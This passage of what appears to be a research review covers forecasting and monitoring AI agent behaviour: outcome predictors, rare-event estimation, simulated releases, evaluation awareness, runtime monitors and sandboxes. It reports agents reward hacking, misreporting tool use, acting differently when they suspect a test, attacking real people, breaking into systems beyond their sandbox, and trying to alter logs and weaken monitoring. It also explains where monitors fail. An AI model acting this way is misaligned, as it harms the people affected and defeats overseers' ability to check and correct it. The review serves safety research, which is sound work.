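| Mathematics: activations after 4 tokens | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Silva and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues trained and tested their predictors on different tasks. This stops a probe from memorising which tasks are hard, but the probe can still recognise a new task as hard. Their main scores compare runs of different tasks, so it is unclear how much the predictors learned about individual runs beyond the difficulty of the task. Ruan and colleagues' method saved tokens even if it only detected hard tasks, because a developer saves money by abandoning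 any run that would fail.

Li and colleagues also pooled different questions, which should have made prediction easier, yet no measure scored above 0.60 halfway through the research tasks.

### What the run adds to the task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested several existing monitors by comparing runs of the same task by the same model. Early in the runs, the monitors mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Automata scored 0.507 after one turn. EarlyEval had a pooled score of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its within-task score was necessarily 0.50. After the agent's first step, its within-task score was still only 0.49 to 0.52.

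Some monitors seem to succeed partly because they are given information they would not have in practice. Researchers often report a score at the point 25% of the way through a run, but nobody knows where that point is until the run ends. Automata scored 0.63 at the 25% point and 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Predictions based only on the run's final length scored 0.61.

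Activations might contain information that an agent's behaviour does not yet show. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on coding runs collected by Silva and colleagues, predicting the final outcome from activations after one, three, five and ten turns. The average score within tasks was 0.509 for the Qwen model and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. The activations did reveal, almost perfectly, how long the run was and which software project the agent was working on. On Laguna's runs, a predictor based only on length had a higher pooled score than the best probe but scored 0.50 within tasks.

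This does not refute the finding about future edits, because the two sets of probes were for predicting different things. Silva and colleagues predicted the state of the program a given number of steps ahead, from points throughout the run, while the later test was whether the final outcome could be predicted from the first ten turns alone. The later test also left out Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory. The Laguna data were precise enough to rule out a score of about 0.55 or more, but there could still be a weaker signal.

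A run's outcome can become easier to predict as the run goes on. Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the score within tasks rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth. Both figures come from the same runs, so the rise cannot be due to short runs dropping out. But in 67,074 runs by the stronger model Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns.

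Stronger models may be harder to predict. Across runs by 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task score of 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. They don't claim that greater ability was the cause, because the models also differed in other ways. Li and colleagues found no consistent trend across five models. Their most successful model had the highest halfway score, 0.67, but their scores were pooled rather than within-task. If stronger models are harder to predict, most of the figures in these studies will be too optimistic for the best current agents, because the researchers mainly tested small and medium-sized open models.

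Bulut also ran a test with rules fixed in advance. A predictor that used only the model's identity and simple features of the question, such as its topic and length, had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the reasoning raised this to 0.85. With only 17 problems, the confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so early signals might add nothing or a moderate amount.

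### When it pays to stop a run early

Even a weak predictor might be useful if stopping a run did little harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined this by replaying recorded runs to simulate a developer trying to solve as many tasks as possible with a limited number of tokens. Each time the developer started a task, the simulation picked one of that task's recorded runs at random and used its token count and result. They then added artificial monitors of varying accuracy that could stop a run after five turns.

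With a budget of ten million tokens, a monitor had to score about 0.84 within tasks to increase the number of tasks solved, and with five million it needed about 0.93. In a second collection of runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. A false alarm loses a task that the agent would have solved, while a correct one saves only the tokens that the rest of a failing run would have used. A developer with a small budget can also avoid many failures by not starting the hard tasks.

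Choosing which tasks to attempt first made a much larger difference. With two million tokens, the Qwen agent solved about 167 of the 500 tasks when it started with those that another model had found easy and that took few tokens to attempt, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. The replay assumed that the developer already knew each task's average token use, so the gain might be smaller in practice. The thresholds also depend on the tasks and the budget, and they are meant for saving tokens. Someone who wanted to prevent serious harm might accept many more false alarms.

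### Comparing runs of the same task

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence that individual runs are hard to predict. The study compared only runs of the same task, and its predictor still had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95. It used three models and three benchmarks, covering customer service, calls to software functions and medical diagnosis, with 50 runs of each task.

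Their method converts each action and each reply from the environment into a list of numbers. A small transformer then combines these lists into a single point that represents the run. The researchers average the points of some known successes to get one reference point, and those of some known failures to get another. For a new run at distance s from the success point and f from the failure point, the predicted chance of success is

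e^−s / (e^−s + e^−f).

If s is 1 and f is 3, for example, the predicted chance is 88%.

The scores of up to 0.95 are for complete runs, where the last few exchanges may show whether the agent did what the customer wanted. The predictor is then closer to grading a finished run than to forecasting its outcome. This probably isn't the only reason for the high scores, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached only 0.59 and 0.66 within tasks on complete runs in two of their collections. Gill and colleagues also gave their predictor about 33 labelled runs of the same task as examples of success and failure.

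They tested unfinished runs separately, using a version of the predictor that made a prediction only when it was confident. At a confidence threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of the customer-service runs and correctly predicted the outcome of 84% of those. For function calls, it stopped 37% and was correct on 90% of them. On medical diagnosis, its accuracy was close to chance. These figures are not directly comparable with AUROC, because when most runs of a task have the same outcome, a predictor can be right on most of them by always giving the same answer.

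The predictor also needed a good deal of each run as input. Stopping 45% of the customer-service runs saved 20% of all steps. If those runs were average in length, the predictor stopped them a little more than halfway through.

Gill and colleagues therefore show that runs of the same task contain evidence about their outcomes, and that a predictor with examples from that task can use this evidence before a run ends. But a developer must first run the task several times to get the examples, which requires some of the computation that simulation would. This works well for training, where a model may attempt each task 16 times. In one experiment, stopping runs early cut training computation by 47%, but the trained model's success rate was 31.9% instead of 35.0%. Prediction helps much less with a customer's request that the agent will carry out only once.

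### Chance or a missing shortcut

Low prediction scores early in a run could come from random token choice alone, so they do not prove that a shortcut is missing. Suppose that every attempt at a task has a 50% chance of success until turn 30, when one random token choice settles the result. Before then, no predictor could do better than guessing. Even someone who ran a thousand continuations from turn 29 would learn only that the chance was 50%.

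Restarts can help to separate the two explanations. If they show that one run has a 90% chance of success at turn 10 and another has a 10% chance, a predictor that gives both the same risk has missed a difference between them, but if both have a 50% chance, there was no such difference to detect. Shen and colleagues restarted their agent from points throughout 47 failed runs on tasks that it sometimes solved, using an average of 331 continuations per run. In every run, they found a step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%.

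They also had four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, read each transcript and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the step where the chance of success fell most. The researchers checked 95 of the marked steps with extra restarts, and the measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. About a quarter of the marks came after the run was already almost certain to fail.

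This suggests that fast predictors miss some information that simulation can reveal. The evidence is limited because the language models were asked to find a mistake, not to forecast a result, and a mistake can be harmless if the agent would later correct it. A small fall would also be hard to detect with as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step. If the models did miss a signal, another method might still find it.

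### From failed tasks to harmful conduct

Before an agent attempts a task, developers can predict fairly well how often it will succeed, especially if other models have attempted the same task. The outcome of a particular attempt is often clear near its end. Earlier in a run, on tasks the agent solves only some of the time, predictors have so far done little better than guessing unless they had labelled runs of the same task. None of the studies tested whether the exact actions of a whole run can be predicted.

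Almost all of this evidence concerns failed tasks, and harmful conduct could be easier or harder to predict. An agent may fail because of one unlucky choice among many, whereas a harmful aim might influence a whole run. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) is one of the few studies of misconduct. It examines reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and reports that the associated activations often rise early in the reasoning and remain high. That would give a monitor more time to respond than if the model decided at the last moment, although this signal might reflect a model's general tendency more than what it will do in a particular run.

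Chan and colleagues also studied harm, but they pooled different requests, so part of the probe's success may come from recognising requests that the model usually refuses. This matters less for safety than for saving tokens, since a developer can block a dangerous answer without knowing whether the warning came from the request or the reasoning. But the models in the study answered questions without using tools, so the result may not carry over to an agent that meets an opportunity for harm halfway through an ordinary task.

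Harmful conduct is also much rarer than failure in most settings, which makes individual warnings less reliable. Suppose one run in a thousand is harmful, and a predictor flags 90% of harmful runs and 5% of the others. In 100,000 runs it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so fewer than one warning in fifty would be correct.

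## Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur

A developer who cannot tell which runs will cause harm may still be able to forecast how many will. If each of 100,000 independent runs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, about 100 will do so, and the total will usually fall between 80 and 120.

The developer first has to estimate the rate from tests, and this takes a lot of runs if the behaviour is rare. At the same rate, 10,000 test runs would produce about ten harmful ones, but five or fifteen would not be surprising. For a behaviour with probability p, the relative error of an estimate from n runs is about

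1/√(np),

so an estimate that is accurate to about 10% requires around 100 harmful runs. The test conditions must also resemble real use, because a precise estimate for one set of tasks, users and tools may be wrong for another.

### What a clean test rules out

Often the behaviour that worries a developer most never occurs in testing. Suppose that 3,000 independent runs contain no harmful one. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the p for which a clean test would have a 5% chance:

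(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001.

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million runs would still include about 1,000 harmful ones. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this test cannot establish that. In general, the bound after n clean runs is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million requires about three million clean runs.

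This calculation assumes that testers notice every harmful run. If they miss half of them, the bound doubles to about 1 in 500. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a search for cheating, such as attacks on systems outside the task, in tests of hacking skills. The institute used a language model to check the transcripts and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the checker may have missed some cases. Every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so a developer could not have used capability to forecast a new model's rate.

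### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test in which a model never misbehaves can still show how close it came to doing so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast risks in deployments much larger than the test. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour being studied. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once.

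Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. The researchers forecast these as follows:

1. They measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
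4. They extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that about one prompt in n will exceed.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of distribution. The table shows an invented example in which the points fall exactly on the line. A test of 1,000 prompts could supply the first two rows, and the other two are forecasts.

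| Rarity of the prompt | Its elicitation probability | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.8 |

The score rises by about 0.7 from each row to the next. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably not have produced the behaviour at all, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produces it about a tenth of the time.

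Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence. A single forward pass over that sentence gives the probability of each token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the elicitation probability without any sampling. This works only when the tester can write down the exact text in advance.

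The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

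In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would have more than a 50% chance of eliciting that information.

They also studied misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. The average forecasting error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on questions where no test prompt had made the model favour the misaligned option, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. They also warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

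### When the line is wrong

The straight line describes only the kinds of prompt included in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum give a proof that separates the sources of error. Random variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits the finding that the line was too low only 34% of the time. But if the test leaves out a rare and risky kind of prompt that appears in deployment, the forecast can be far too low.

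Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

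No method can reliably forecast behaviour on rare prompts from common prompts that carry little information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead. They repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the second from the first, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. But a model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In an early experiment with a model that was supposed to keep a password secret, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The researchers then blocked the parts of each training update that would raise a prompt's risk score. With this restriction, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest leak probability also fell sharply.

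The method has also been extended to a very simple agent, a small network that moves through a grid towards a goal and has to avoid traps. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. A test of 96 grids usually included none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three. Training for predictability reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. An agent with a command line and a web browser can fail in many more ways than this one, and training can make only known kinds of failure easier to forecast.

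### Making a rare event common

Even with a single fixed prompt, random token choice may cause harm in one run out of a billion. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate such probabilities by altering the model's weights so that the event becomes common, then correcting for the alteration. If p(y) is the probability of a text y under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the altered one, the estimate from n samples of the altered model is

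(1/n) Σᵢ Φ(yᵢ) p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where Φ is 1 if the event occurs in the text and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the altered model produces the event in 100 of 1,000 samples, and that each of those texts is 100,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimate is then 0.1 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to see the event once.

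The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, such as the appearance of a particular token. Yang and colleagues tested it on small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, because checking the estimates requires a lot of sampling.

Long runs make the correction unstable. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is a product with one factor for every token, so small differences compound. If the altered model made every token 1% more likely, the ratio for a text of 1,000 tokens would be about 1 in 21,000. A few texts with unusually large ratios can dominate the estimate. The problem can be worse for agents, whose runs may contain a million tokens. The altered model would also need a safe environment in which to carry out the harmful actions.

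*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines the two approaches. It efficiently estimates the probability of a harmful response to each tested prompt, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk from untested prompts.

### Simulating a release

Developers can also make a test resemble real use by building it from records of real use. OpenAI has begun to do this as part of its safety reviews, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The procedure has four steps:

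1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use another model to label each kind of misbehaviour in the responses. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast.
4. After the release, label a sample of the new model's real responses in the same way, and compare.

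*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how this worked for several models in the GPT-5 series. Their main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. The table shows six of the results, as cases per 100,000 responses.

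| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in the last row, was the least accurate, off by a factor of 21. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information.

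Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories and less accurate in 9. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories, but a developer does not know in advance which rates will change that much.

The simulation was better than OpenAI's usual test at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The usual test uses prompts that had caused trouble before. Over three releases, there were 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual test predicted seven.

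To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again in its real conversations. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 responses for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list, and found none. If one example were enough for the search to detect a new kind, the bound of 3/n would put the rate of any one new kind below about 1 in 230,000. The researchers assumed it would take ten examples and allowed for up to ten new kinds, which weakened the bound to about 1 in 35,000. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in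 a simulation of one million.

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public dataset. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when the simulation used recent ChatGPT conversations. In a separate post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate.

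Agents are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model use real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' outputs, using about 120,000 recorded runs of OpenAI's coding agent by company employees. This simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool outputs and read-only network services. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

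When GPT-5.4 repeated its own recorded work in this simulator, its rates of misconduct were similar to the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulator is realistic, but it does not test how well the method forecasts how a new model will behave, since a new model may depart further from the recorded runs.

### Long tasks, changing use and shared causes

All of these methods need many samples, and samples from an agent are expensive. If a run takes two million tokens, a clean test of 3,000 runs takes six billion. Measuring elicitation probabilities would take even more tokens, because each task has to be run many times. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 200 billion. Developers can save money by testing shorter tasks, but they may then miss behaviour that appears only after hours of failed attempts.

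Rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category of misbehaviour, the weekly rate varied more during one model's period of use than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations, but even those cannot include tools that do not exist yet or attackers who adapt to the new model.

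The bound from a clean test also depends on the runs being independent. Suppose a developer tests an agent in 30 environments, with 100 runs in each, and the environment alone determines whether the agent misbehaves. The 3,000 runs then give no more information than 30, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations were not independent either.

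Shared causes can also make failures cluster after release. At the same average rate of 1 in 1,000 runs, a company might see one harmful run a day for years, or hundreds of agents might misbehave in the same hour because they all read the same message or received the same faulty update. A company prepared for the first pattern may be unable to cope with the second.

### When a model recognises the test

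A test can also differ from real use because the model suspects it is being tested. In one pre-release test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

If a model behaves differently when it believes it is in a test, the measured rate is a mixture:

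measured rate = a × (rate when it believes this) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not),

where a is the share of test runs in which it believes this. As an extreme example, take a model that never misbehaves when it believes it is in a test, and does so in 1% of runs otherwise. If a is 96%, the measured rate will be about 0.04%, which is too low by a factor of 25. Of 3,000 test runs, only about 120 could reveal the problem, and there is a 30% chance that none of them would. The developer would then report a clean test and a bound of 1 in 1,000, while a million runs in real use could produce 10,000 harmful ones.

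The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 is such a model. A model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and it can reach that conclusion without acting differently. Forecasting how Mythos 5.2 will behave in real use would require knowing how much the suspicion changes what it does.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines some evidence Anthropic has published on this effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a second model scored them. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse,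 or by how much. Without that information, forecasters cannot use the 43% to correct a measured rate of behaviour.

Even the direction of the correction is uncertain. Mythos 5 often justified its attack on the software project by reasoning that the people involved were simulated. A model like this might misbehave more often in tests than in real use, even though one would expect it to behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Oversight can also change what a model writes. According to 凤凰网科技, agents in OpenAI's tests wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

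Simulations based on real conversations make models much less suspicious that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's responses in real use, in their simulation and in tests designed to reveal scheming (secretly working against the developers' aims).

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
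| The reasoning discusses how others will check or score the work | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% |
| The reasoning states that this is a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 27% |

These figures are for an older model and may be too low for newer ones. Ordinary conversations also rarely give a model a chance to do something catastrophic. Testers can create such chances in invented scenarios, but models recognise these tests most easily. To reduce this problem, AISI has built a tool that makes its alignment tests look more like real deployments.

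Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. Good conduct by a model that suspects it is being tested is much weaker evidence of safety, and repeating the test does little to strengthen it.

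## What runtime monitoring can take over from prediction

Developers who cannot predict what an agent will do can still watch it work and stop it if something goes wrong. A system that does this during a run is a runtime monitor. The argument for putting more safety work into monitors and less into prediction goes as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee what an agent will do over a long run.
2. A monitor can recognise harm as it develops.
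3. The monitor, or a person it alerts, can intervene in time.
4. Developers should therefore move effort from prediction to monitoring.

Long runs are partly predictable. OpenAI has used simulated releases to forecast the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour to within a factor of about two. But nobody seems able to foresee a run's exact actions, and early signals about how a particular run will end are usually weak. The argument for monitoring requires only that nobody can reliably tell in advance which runs will cause harm. It doesn't depend on irreducibility. A developer who can't predict a run because its tokens are random, or because a tool's replies are unknown, has just as much reason to watch it.

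The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption, which is that monitors can do everything developers now use predictions for.

### What a monitor reads

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working properly. Most monitors use actions, written reasoning, activations or some combination of these.

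An action monitor reads the agent's requests to use tools and the results. If the agent repairing auth.ts asks to delete a folder outside the project, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the folder's location with the project's and refuse the request. Less clear-cut cases need judgement, and Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Loss of Oversight* that developers now commonly use another language model to supply it. They describe monitoring actions alone as a baseline that works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating.

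An agent's written reasoning can reveal a purpose that its actions do not. Changing the expected result in a test file could be a legitimate correction, but not if the agent has just written that changing the test is the quickest way to make it pass. *Loss of Oversight* calls the chain of thought the most informative signal currently available. The blackmail experiments suggested that a model's stated reasons may not cause its behaviour. This matters less to a monitor than to an investigator, because a statement that reliably accompanies an attack is a useful warning even if it does not help cause the attack.

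Reading an agent's reasoning can also give early warning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a report in which OpenAI stated that the monitor it now uses to read chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitor was not running at the time, so OpenAI is judging in hindsight, and it has an interest in the answer.

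Monitors that read activations are less mature. According to *Loss of Oversight*, some commercial products are starting to use simple probes, while more advanced methods remain experimental. Activation monitors could detect reasoning that a model never writes down, which the other two kinds would miss unless it showed in the model's actions.

Developers can also have the model assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, telling it to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment covers whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because it reuses the stored results of processing the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method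 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can also be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment to find harmful users, but it may work less well when the model itself causes the harm. When questioned in the UK institute's replays, Mythos 5 often answered that its attack would harm a real person, so asking it might have raised an alarm. But as the attack went on, its answers more often described the maintainer as simulated.

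### Why the next action is easier to judge

Before a run starts, a forecaster who wants the probability of harm has to consider every trajectory the run might take:

P(harm) = Σ_τ P(τ) h(τ),

where P(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ, and h(τ) is 1 if that trajectory causes harm and 0 if it does not. By the time the agent proposes its 200th action, nearly all of those trajectories are out of the question. The software has already picked the earlier tokens, and the environment has sent its replies. The monitor has to judge only one proposed action, given one known history.

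A monitor can observe what a model does during a run instead of simulating the run in advance, so the theorems about prediction are a smaller obstacle to monitoring. In the earlier example, a model simulates a program and deletes a file only if the program stops. No method can always predict whether such a model will delete the file, but a monitor can wait for the deletion request and block it.

Monitoring has less of an advantage over prediction when an action's effects are hard to predict. If an agent writes a long program and asks to run it, the monitor has to work out what the program will do, which can be as difficult as predicting the agent. Running the program in an isolated copy of the environment may help, but that means relying on simulation again. A change to a company's code may also do no harm until months later, when an unusual input reaches it.

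### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is stop a system that is about to break them. Its decision can depend on the steps the system has taken and the one it is about to take, but not on later steps or on what the system might have done instead.

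Let σ be a run, σ[..i] its first i steps, and A(σ) the statement that the monitor accepts σ. Schneider shows that any rule such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run separately, so whether one run is acceptable never depends on other runs.
- If A(τ) is false for a partial run τ, then A is false for every continuation of τ. The monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it, because the run might end first.
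- If A(σ) is false, there is some i for which A(σ[..i]) is false. In other words, every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some particular bad thing never happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the bad thing need not be dangerous. No monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a rule that is not a safety property.

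One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file.

| What has happened so far | The program asks to read a file | The program asks to send a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has not read a file | Allow, and remember this | Allow | Allow |
| It has read a file | Allow | Stop the run | Allow |

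Reading a file and sending a message may each be harmless, so a monitor needs memory to enforce this rule. Remembering one fact is enough for any program, however complicated.

The next table applies Schneider's conditions to rules that a developer might want for an agent.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes a file outside the project | Yes | The monitor can see the request and refuse it |
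| The agent makes at most 50 tool calls | Yes | The monitor can count the calls |
| The agent eventually repairs the fault | No | An unfinished run might still succeed, and stopping it would prevent that |
| The agent finishes within an hour | No | Stopping the agent does not stop the clock |
| The agent's messages reveal nothing about a confidential file | Not exactly | The answer depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different |
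| At most one run in 1,000 contains an insult | No | The rule concerns many runs together |

To protect the confidential file, a developer could enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after the agent reads it. This prevents leaks through messages but also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes that, in the extreme case, a rule forbidding every run enforces every safety property. Alternatively, the developer could restart the agent many times with a different file and see whether its messages change. This requires simulation and goes beyond Schneider's kind of monitor because it uses information about alternative runs.

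Later researchers proved that monitors can enforce more rules if they can also insert actions or suppress individual ones. For example, such a monitor might hold back a payment until the seller has delivered.

Schneider's guarantees also hold only if the monitor can observe every relevant step, can stop the system, and is out of the system's reach. He warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule must cover them all. This is a serious problem for an agent with a command line. Tampering is also a concern, since 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, although their reasoning remained transparent in these cases.

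The rule against misleading the user can be a safety property, since a violation happens at a definite point, when the agent sends its message. But if the monitor relies on a language model to recognise misleading messages, it can no longer guarantee that the rule is followed.

### Permissions and sandboxes

A developer can also limit what an agent is able to do. Permissions determine which tools, files and accounts it can use, and a sandbox isolates its actions from other systems. An agent that can change only a copy of one project cannot delete the customer's database, so the developer does not need a forecast or an accurate monitor to prevent that harm.

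Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which Schneider traces to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Under this principle, every user or program should have only the access it needs for its task. An agent repairing auth.ts might be allowed to change the project folder and run the tests, but not to access the internet.

A sandbox may make the agent fail at tasks it could otherwise have done. Without internet access, the agent can't install a missing library or look up a recent change to one. If the fault is in a file outside the project, the agent can report it but not fix it. An agent that answers customers' email must be able to send email, so no sandbox that lets it do its job can rule out a harmful message.

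Safety testers have the same problem. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after agents used that access to act against real people. The institute tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. By 1 October, about two months after reporting the incident, it was able to resume most of its testing.

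People can also set up a sandbox incorrectly. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of hacking skills. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both failed operational security and the models' conduct, including their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

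### Most alarms may be false

Because serious misconduct is rare in most settings, monitors have the same problem with false alarms as predictors of harmful runs. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
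| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
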